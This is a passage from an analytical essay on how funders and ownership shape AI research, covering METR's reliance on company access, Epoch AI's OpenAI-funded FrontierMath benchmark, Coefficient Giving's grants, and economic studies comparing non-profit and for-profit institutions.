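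METR's weak point is that it depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation. They give it free access to their models and the computing power that large tests require. METR could replace a lost donor, but only Anthropic can supply an unreleased Anthropic model. A company that disliked one report could refuse to take part in the next, and METR could then test only the models that any customer can buy from that company. Pfeffer and Salancik would regard the companies as powerful suppliers even though they don't pay METR for its verdicts. METR publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove.

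METR has become stricter about gifts. Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, once said that METR would take money from individual employees of AI companies as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any gift made by employees of the leading companies or at their direction, according to its fundraising page, *METR*. This policy has become expensive because Anthropic's listing in November made many of its employees rich, and some of them have pledged shares to charity and worry about the risks METR studies. Barnes also said that the companies' soaring salaries made it harder for METR to recruit.

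### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI, founded in 2022, collects data on AI models, chips and data centres and publishes most of it free. It is funded by donations and paid work, such as private reports for a British research agency, according to its *What is Epoch?*. Its contract work for OpenAI damaged its reputation for independence.

In 2024 Epoch wanted to build a mathematics test too hard for existing AI. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems, for roughly $300 to $1,000 each. Epoch approached several possible funders, and OpenAI agreed to pay. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see both the problems and solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the scores, but it could not share the problems with anyone else without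 OpenAI's written permission. It also needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming its sponsor, OpenAI. It had asked beforehand for permission to do so, but received it only shortly before December 20, when OpenAI presented a new model, o3. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of the problems, and o3 solved about 25%. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper, but still did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and had the answers.

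A contractor made the arrangement widely known in January 2025 with a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch had told the mathematicians to keep their problems secret and not to send them by email. Most of them thought that only Epoch would see the solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch's contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, but many never heard this. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and admitted that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions.

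A company that has the answers could train its model on them or, less obviously, test several versions of a model on the problems and keep the one that scores best. It could do either without anyone publishing anything false. Epoch had only a verbal promise that OpenAI would not train on the material. Besiroglu also mentioned a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, but bruce pointed out in *bruce's Shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, that this set did not exist yet.

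Epoch was still completing the set, and planned to give OpenAI 50 problems without their solutions. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems would get 12 or 13 right on average, but by chance it might get as few as 7 or as many as 18. With so few problems, the set could reveal that a company had trained heavily on the answers, but a smaller advantage would be easy to miss.

There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% in Epoch's test. OpenAI's own test used more computing power, a slightly different model and an earlier version of Epoch's problem set, so the two scores are not directly comparable. But Epoch's contract allowed it to publish results that embarrassed its sponsor, and it published this one.

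Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It continued the work and accepted a further commission from OpenAI for harder problems. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* now states that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Transparency* (2026) repeats the promise and adds that Epoch charges companies at least what an industry consultant would, so that donors do not subsidise them. It also discloses that Epoch invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares so that it will have more money if AI becomes more important. However, an organisation that publishes influential data on AI's progress might do better to invest in something else.

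### How much depends on Coefficient Giving

Most of Epoch's money comes from elsewhere. Coefficient Giving mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grants below are listed on Epoch AI's *Our Funding* page and an earlier version of it.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2.0 million | General support |
| 2023 | $7.1 million | General support |
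| 2024 | $4.1 million | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8.5 million | General support |
| March 2026 | $2.7 million | Public data on data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing |
| October 2026 | $22.7 million | General support |

These grants total almost $48 million, and the latest accounts for nearly half of that. Tallinn, another of Epoch's larger donors, gave $600,000 in January 2025. About 93% of the money from Coefficient is core funding, as Ai2's funding was before its main funder changed.

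Much of the field is in the same position. In December 2024 the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which gives mostly on Coefficient's advice. The estimate excludes company and government spending and is two years old. Gifts from Anthropic's newly rich employees could quickly reduce Good Ventures' share.

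Todd worried about the areas that Good Ventures would not support. It had recently withdrawn from several, including work on whether AI systems might be sentient and some think tanks close to the Republican Party, and groups in those areas had few other sources of funding. Gebru had made a broader attack in *Wired* in 2022, arguing that wealthy supporters of effective altruism, a movement associated with Moskovitz and Tallinn, had used their money to steer researchers towards the imagined dangers of superintelligent machines and away from the harm that AI companies were already doing.

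Moskovitz answered in 2024 that he was limited more by attention and reputation than by money, and that he would be glad to see other donors take over what he had dropped. In 2025 the foundation publicly appealed for more funders to enter AI safety. It changed its name that November, partly because it wanted to advise many donors instead of mainly one couple. Moskovitz and the foundation thus concede that the field depends on too few people, but deny, rightly, that he and Tuna have a duty to pay for everything. Until other donors appear, though, researchers will keep choosing topics they think Coefficient will like.

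Epoch's history suggests that Coefficient tolerates a good deal of controversy at the organizations it funds. In 2025 Besiroglu and two colleagues left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work, and the move angered many people concerned about AI safety. Coefficient made its largest grant to Epoch the following year.

A non-profit is also less independent of AI companies when its donors own shares in them. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz invested too. Neither is known to have used a grant to protect that investment, but a critical report on Anthropic could cost them money.

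### Donors choose founders

Like the Turing Institute's case, these support the prediction that money decides the research agenda, but here donors mostly decided which organisations could grow. None is known to have made an existing organisation change its subject. DAIR and Epoch have the same legal form but almost opposite ideas of what matters about AI, and each found foundations that already agreed with it. The FrontierMath contract is the clearest case of a funder's direct control, but it covered disclosure and the use of the results more than the research itself.

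The non-profit form is harder to credit for this research. AI companies would probably not have paid for the Data Workers' Inquiry, and might not have published a score of 10% for their own model. But Gebru and Bengio wanted to do this research before they chose a legal structure, which is the sorting that Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts. Epoch agreed to keep OpenAI's name secret because it needed a sponsor, even though it had no owners who stood to profit.

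FrontierMath also gives some support to the prediction of weak accountability. A contractor exposed the arrangement on a public forum months after Epoch had agreed to it, and there is no sign that Epoch's board, its donors or a regulator had objected before then. Epoch then quickly published the terms, since an organisation that sells measurements has a lot to lose when people stop trusting it.

As Glaeser would expect, researchers set the agenda at DAIR and LawZero, but those researchers are the founders. Bengio chose LawZero's scientific direction, Scientist AI, before its board was in place, and he sits on that board. If Scientist AI fails, the board will have to decide whether LawZero has any other purpose.

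## What studies of many organisations find

The unusual research at Gebru's and Bengio's institutes may be due to their founders rather than their legal form. Studies that compare hundreds of organisations have the same problem, which statisticians call selection. People choose where to work, and founders choose a legal form, for reasons that also affect the research.

### How sorting can look like an effect of ownership

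Suppose 100 researchers are looking for jobs, and 40 of them want to study the harm AI products do. A company and a non-profit laboratory have 50 places each, and both let their staff study anything they like. The 40 expect a friendlier reception at the non-profit, so 35 go there and 5 join the company. A survey would then find 70% of the non-profit's researchers studying harm, compared with 10% of the company's. Neither institution has changed anybody's topic, but the gap could look like strong evidence that ownership matters.

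The survey could give the same figures if the company discouraged such work. Assigning staff by lottery would distinguish the two cases, because about 20 of the 40 would go to each place. If 40% of the staff at each place then studied harm, sorting would explain the whole gap. If the company's share fell well below 40%, that would show its managers were steering people away from the subject.

Even with sorting, a non-profit can change which research exists by paying people to do work that nobody else would pay them to do. If the non-profit closed, and the company hired only people who wanted to improve its products, 35 researchers might have to find another subject. A survey can't measure this effect, because that would require knowing what the same people would have done elsewhere.

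Researchers aren't randomly assigned to jobs, so economists look for other ways to make fair comparisons. The comparison of HHMI's scientists with NIH grant-holders matched people with similar records. Scott Stern's study of what biologists give up for scientific freedom compared several job offers made to the same person. Myers (2024), in a set of teaching slides called *The Economics of Science*, explains that the most able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, so a comparison between different people would hide how much pay they give up for freedom. Comparing offers made to the same person avoids this problem because it holds ability constant.

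### What a stock market listing does to invention

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) came closer to random assignment by comparing American companies that listed on the stock market with companies that applied to list and then withdrew. In a draft of the paper, Bernstein (2011) counted 1,488 firms with patents that listed between 1985 and 2003 and 323 that withdrew. Both groups wanted to list, so they were at a similar stage of development. But the firms with the best prospects might still have been more likely to complete the listing.

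He avoided this problem by using the weeks after a firm files its papers, when it is seeking investors. If technology shares fall during those weeks, investors offer less and some firms withdraw. Over the two months after filing, the NASDAQ index rose by an average of 3% for the firms that listed and fell by 6% for those that withdrew. A two-month swing in the index is a poor guide to how good one firm's inventions will be over the next five years, relative to others in its field, so it determines almost at random whether a firm that could go either way ends up listing.

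A simplified version of Bernstein's illustration, which scores each firm's later inventions out of 10, shows why this helps. Strong firms would score 10 if they stayed private, middling firms 7 and weak firms 4, and listing lowers any firm's score by 2 points. Strong firms always list, weak firms always withdraw, and middling firms list only if the market rises.

| Firm | Market rises | Market falls |
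|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lists, scores 8 | Lists, scores 8 |
| Middling | Lists, scores 5 | Withdraws, scores 7 |
| Weak | Withdraws, scores 4 | Withdraws, scores 4 |
| Average score | 5.67 | 6.33 |

The right comparison is between the columns, where the average score is two-thirds of a point lower when the market rises. Only one firm in three changes its decision with the market, so that firm must account for the whole difference, and listing lowers its score by three times two-thirds, or 2 points. Comparing the firms that listed, which average 7, with those that withdrew, which average 5, would wrongly suggest that listing improves inventions by 2 points.

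Bernstein found that going public cut citations to a firm's patents by 40%, while the number of patents stayed the same. Leading inventors became more likely to leave, and the work of those who stayed became less original. The firms partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies. Within five years, patents from the acquired companies made up almost a third of the firms' portfolios.

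The estimated fall was 50% in the draft, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size. Bernstein also found that market swings after a firm had made its decision did not predict its later patents. That makes it less likely that the index reflected something else about the firms.

He thinks that managers of listed companies fear for their jobs and prefer conventional projects that investors can easily understand. In the draft, the effect was weaker where the chief executive also chaired the board and was harder to remove. But listed firms might also have turned to selling their existing inventions because they now had the money to do so.

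All of Bernstein's companies had shareholders before and after deciding whether to list, so his study shows that a change of owners can alter research, but not what happens to research when there are no shareholders. It also covers only firms whose decision depended on the stock market. Anthropic may not have been one of them, and its founders' majority of the ordinary votes should protect its managers from the pressure Bernstein describes. At OpenAI, Brockman's six-month deadline suggests that some of that pressure begins before a listing.

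### Hospitals with and without owners

Comparing institutions that have shareholders with institutions that don't requires a field where many of both do the same work, such as American hospitals. Horwitz (2005), in *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, looked at more than 30 services in urban general hospitals from 1988 to 2000. Slightly fewer than two-thirds of the hospitals were non-profits, and companies and governments each owned about half of the rest.

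Horwitz sorted the services by how profitable hospitals thought they were. She then estimated how likely each type of hospital was to offer them, adjusting for hospital size, region and teaching status, and for the age, income and race of people living within ten miles.

| Likelihood of offering the service | For-profit | Non-profit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery (profitable) | 41% | 34% | 28% |
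| Psychiatric emergency care (unprofitable) | 41% | 48% | 56% |
| Home health care, 1988 | 18% | 41% | 38% |
| Home health care, 1996, after years of generous payment | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Home health care is the most informative case because its profitability changed. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, paid for it generously until Congress changed the rules in 1997. By 2000, the likelihood of offering it had fallen by 37.5 percentage points at for-profit hospitals, 7.7 at non-profits and 1.5 at government hospitals. The payment rules changed for every hospital at once, so differences in location or patients are unlikely to explain why the hospitals reacted so differently. Another form of sorting could still contribute, if managers who care most about profit prefer to work for for-profit hospitals.

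Horwitz and Austin Nichols later found the same order for 2004 to 2019, according to Fierce Healthcare's *For-profit urban hospitals less likely to carry unprofitable service lines than nonprofit*. Compared with similar for-profit hospitals, non-profits were 6.2 percentage points more likely to offer unprofitable services, and government hospitals were 9 points more likely (Healthcare Dive).

The figures are self-reported survey data, and by 2000 about 26% of for-profit hospitals and 14% of non-profits failed to report whether they had emergency services. Horwitz filled some gaps with answers from neighbouring years. Studying hospitals that had changed their legal form would have been the most direct test, but she chose not to rely on them because there were few and many were losing money. For psychiatric emergency care, only one of her two statistical tests detected a difference between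 non-profits and for-profits.

Even so, this is the best evidence from any field that ownership affects what an institution does. It supports only a modest version of that claim, because non-profit hospitals also expanded home care when it paid well, and hospitals of all types were more likely to offer a profitable service than an unprofitable one. Horwitz also found that a hospital's services varied with who owned the hospitals nearby, which suggests that competition with companies may weaken a non-profit's distinct aims. OpenAI's competition with Google could be an example from AI.

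Hospital managers know in advance that psychiatric emergencies will lose money, but laboratory directors often can't tell which basic research will be profitable. Non-profit and for-profit laboratories should therefore differ most clearly in research that is close to a product or could damage a product's reputation.

### The price of a new topic

A funder that wants more work on a subject can try paying scientists to take it up, and Myers (2020) estimated the cost of doing so in *The Elasticity of Science*. The NIH lets most applicants choose their own topics, but it also issues calls for proposals on narrow subjects such as brain tumours in children, usually with $2–3 million set aside for each call. Myers scored how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier work and looked at who applied.

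A scientist who ignores a $3 million funding call slightly outside their field but applies to a $2 million call inside it shows something about how much funding they would forgo to stay close to their current work. Myers used many such choices to infer how much more money it takes to draw scientists a given distance from their field. He also had to correct for competition, because a larger sum attracts more applicants and so lowers each one's chance of winning. Without that correction, he would have underestimated scientists' interest in money.

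*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that scientists would have to expect to receive roughly $4 million to change the direction of their work by 30%, a common size of change in the data. That is much more than the NIH awards under any of its usual grants. The abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), said a small shift would take four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Closeness to past work mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call for applications had roughly 100 times the effect on applying that being at the 80th percentile had.

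Myers then compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners did move their research towards the subject of the call. In 2019 he wrote that this change faded after four to five years, but in his 2024 slides he described it as persistent.

A funder can redirect an institution even if hardly any of its scientists will change direction, so these results are compatible with the prediction that funders decide the research agenda. A funder can choose people who already want to do the work, as the foundations behind DAIR and Epoch AI did. It can also pay an institution for different projects and let the staff decide whether to stay, and senior researchers did leave both Ai2 and the Turing Institute.

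Myers studied biomedical scientists, who train for years in one speciality and can usually apply for another grant on a topic of their own. AI researchers may switch topics for less money, since the same methods often work on many problems. A researcher whose employer has a single funder also has fewer ways to refuse a topic the funder wants.

### Companies and universities in AI

The available studies of AI research mostly compare companies with universities. In an early one, *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) sorted papers from a large online archive, up to August 2020, into more than 500 topics. They measured diversity by how evenly the papers were spread across topics, by how far apart the topics were, and by a combination of the two. By the combined measure, a laboratory that divides its work between language models and medical scans is more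 diverse than one that works on two kinds of language model equally.

Diversity across the field grew quickly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. In random samples of 1,000 papers, those with a company author were less diverse on every measure. Companies focused on subjects such as recommendation systems, advertising and graphics processors, while universities focused on health, ethics and law. Company papers were also more likely to mention code, which suggests that companies shared their software more often at the time.

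Klinger and colleagues found weaker evidence when they compared individual organisations. They tested 188 over three years, allowing for how much each one published. Companies' research was narrower in 15 of the 18 versions of the test, but the difference was more than twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a result seriously, in only five. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the narrowest, along with Google and Microsoft. The first three are private non-profits, so having no shareholders had not given them unusually broad agendas. Large and prestigious laboratories may concentrate on the same popular topics, whoever owns them.

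Companies have been acquiring most of what AI research needs. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs went to companies in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, according to beSpacific's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*. Companies were also hiring eight times as many university staff as in 2006.

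These figures cover people and equipment, not research topics, but many university researchers told Nur Ahmed in interviews that they had dropped lines of research because they could not compete. "They simply don't have the compute or the engineering talent," Ahmed said. Their testimony is direct evidence that the cost of computing can change the research agenda of an institution with no shareholders, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

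The most recent of these studies, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), is about safety. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers about safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

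Safety research made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%). But the companies concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that arise once people use a product, including misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial uses, and factual errors. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered any of these.

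Misinformation is a topic in about 0.5% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers. Factual errors and faulty code are a topic in about 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of university papers. Customers notice when a model makes things up, so a company can profit from fixing that. It has less to gain from publishing evidence that its model helps people spread falsehoods. This fits the idea that companies prefer safety research that also improves the product, but the numbers are small, and the misinformation figure for companies is based on the equivalent of eight papers.

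Ownership can't be the main reason for the neglect of these risks, because universities largely neglected them too. Strauss and colleagues point out that outsiders can't see the records of how people use AI products. A university that wants those records depends on the company that made the product, just as METR depends on companies for access to unreleased models. Strauss and colleagues also blame a preoccupation with catastrophic risks, which they regard as speculative. A reader who shares Bengio's fears would find the same distribution of papers sensible, so the count alone can't show that the companies have the wrong priorities.

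The count used narrow keywords. For example, it included a medical paper only if the title or abstract used terms such as "hospital" or "clinician". It also could not include work that companies did not publish, and Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. The data end before OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's listing.

Concern about the companies' priorities has since spread to other fields. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They objected to AI companies treating famous open problems as a benchmark, and argued that solutions matter less than the understanding mathematicians gain from them. The declaration is evidence of what leading mathematicians fear, but it doesn't measure whether their colleagues have changed what they work on.

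### Where the non-profit laboratories went

None of these three AI studies tests non-profit laboratories separately from universities. Klinger and colleagues counted non-profits separately at one point, and found that non-profits' share of AI papers was stable and lower than their share in other sciences. But when they tested for narrowness, they compared companies with everyone else. Ahmed and colleagues compared industry with academia.

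Strauss and colleagues included no non-profit laboratory and treated OpenAI as a company, although a non-profit's board controlled it for the whole period. They also assigned each author a single employer, favouring institutions in their sample. Several of Ai2's leading scientists hold posts at the University of Washington, which was in the sample, so some of Ai2's work was probably credited to the university.

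The omission matters because universities differ from companies in much more than ownership. They teach students, give professors permanent posts and rely on grants from many sources. If university papers cover more subjects, any of these differences could be the cause. A laboratory like Ai2 employs full-time researchers under managers, as a company does, but has no shareholders, so comparing it with companies would better isolate the effect of ownership.

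There may be too few such laboratories for a conventional statistical test. An alternative is to compare what individual researchers publish before and after they change employers. The researchers who left Ai2 for Microsoft would be a good first case. If they keep working on the same topics but stop publishing their data and code, that would be some evidence that the employer controls publication more than topics. It would not be conclusive, because they chose to move.
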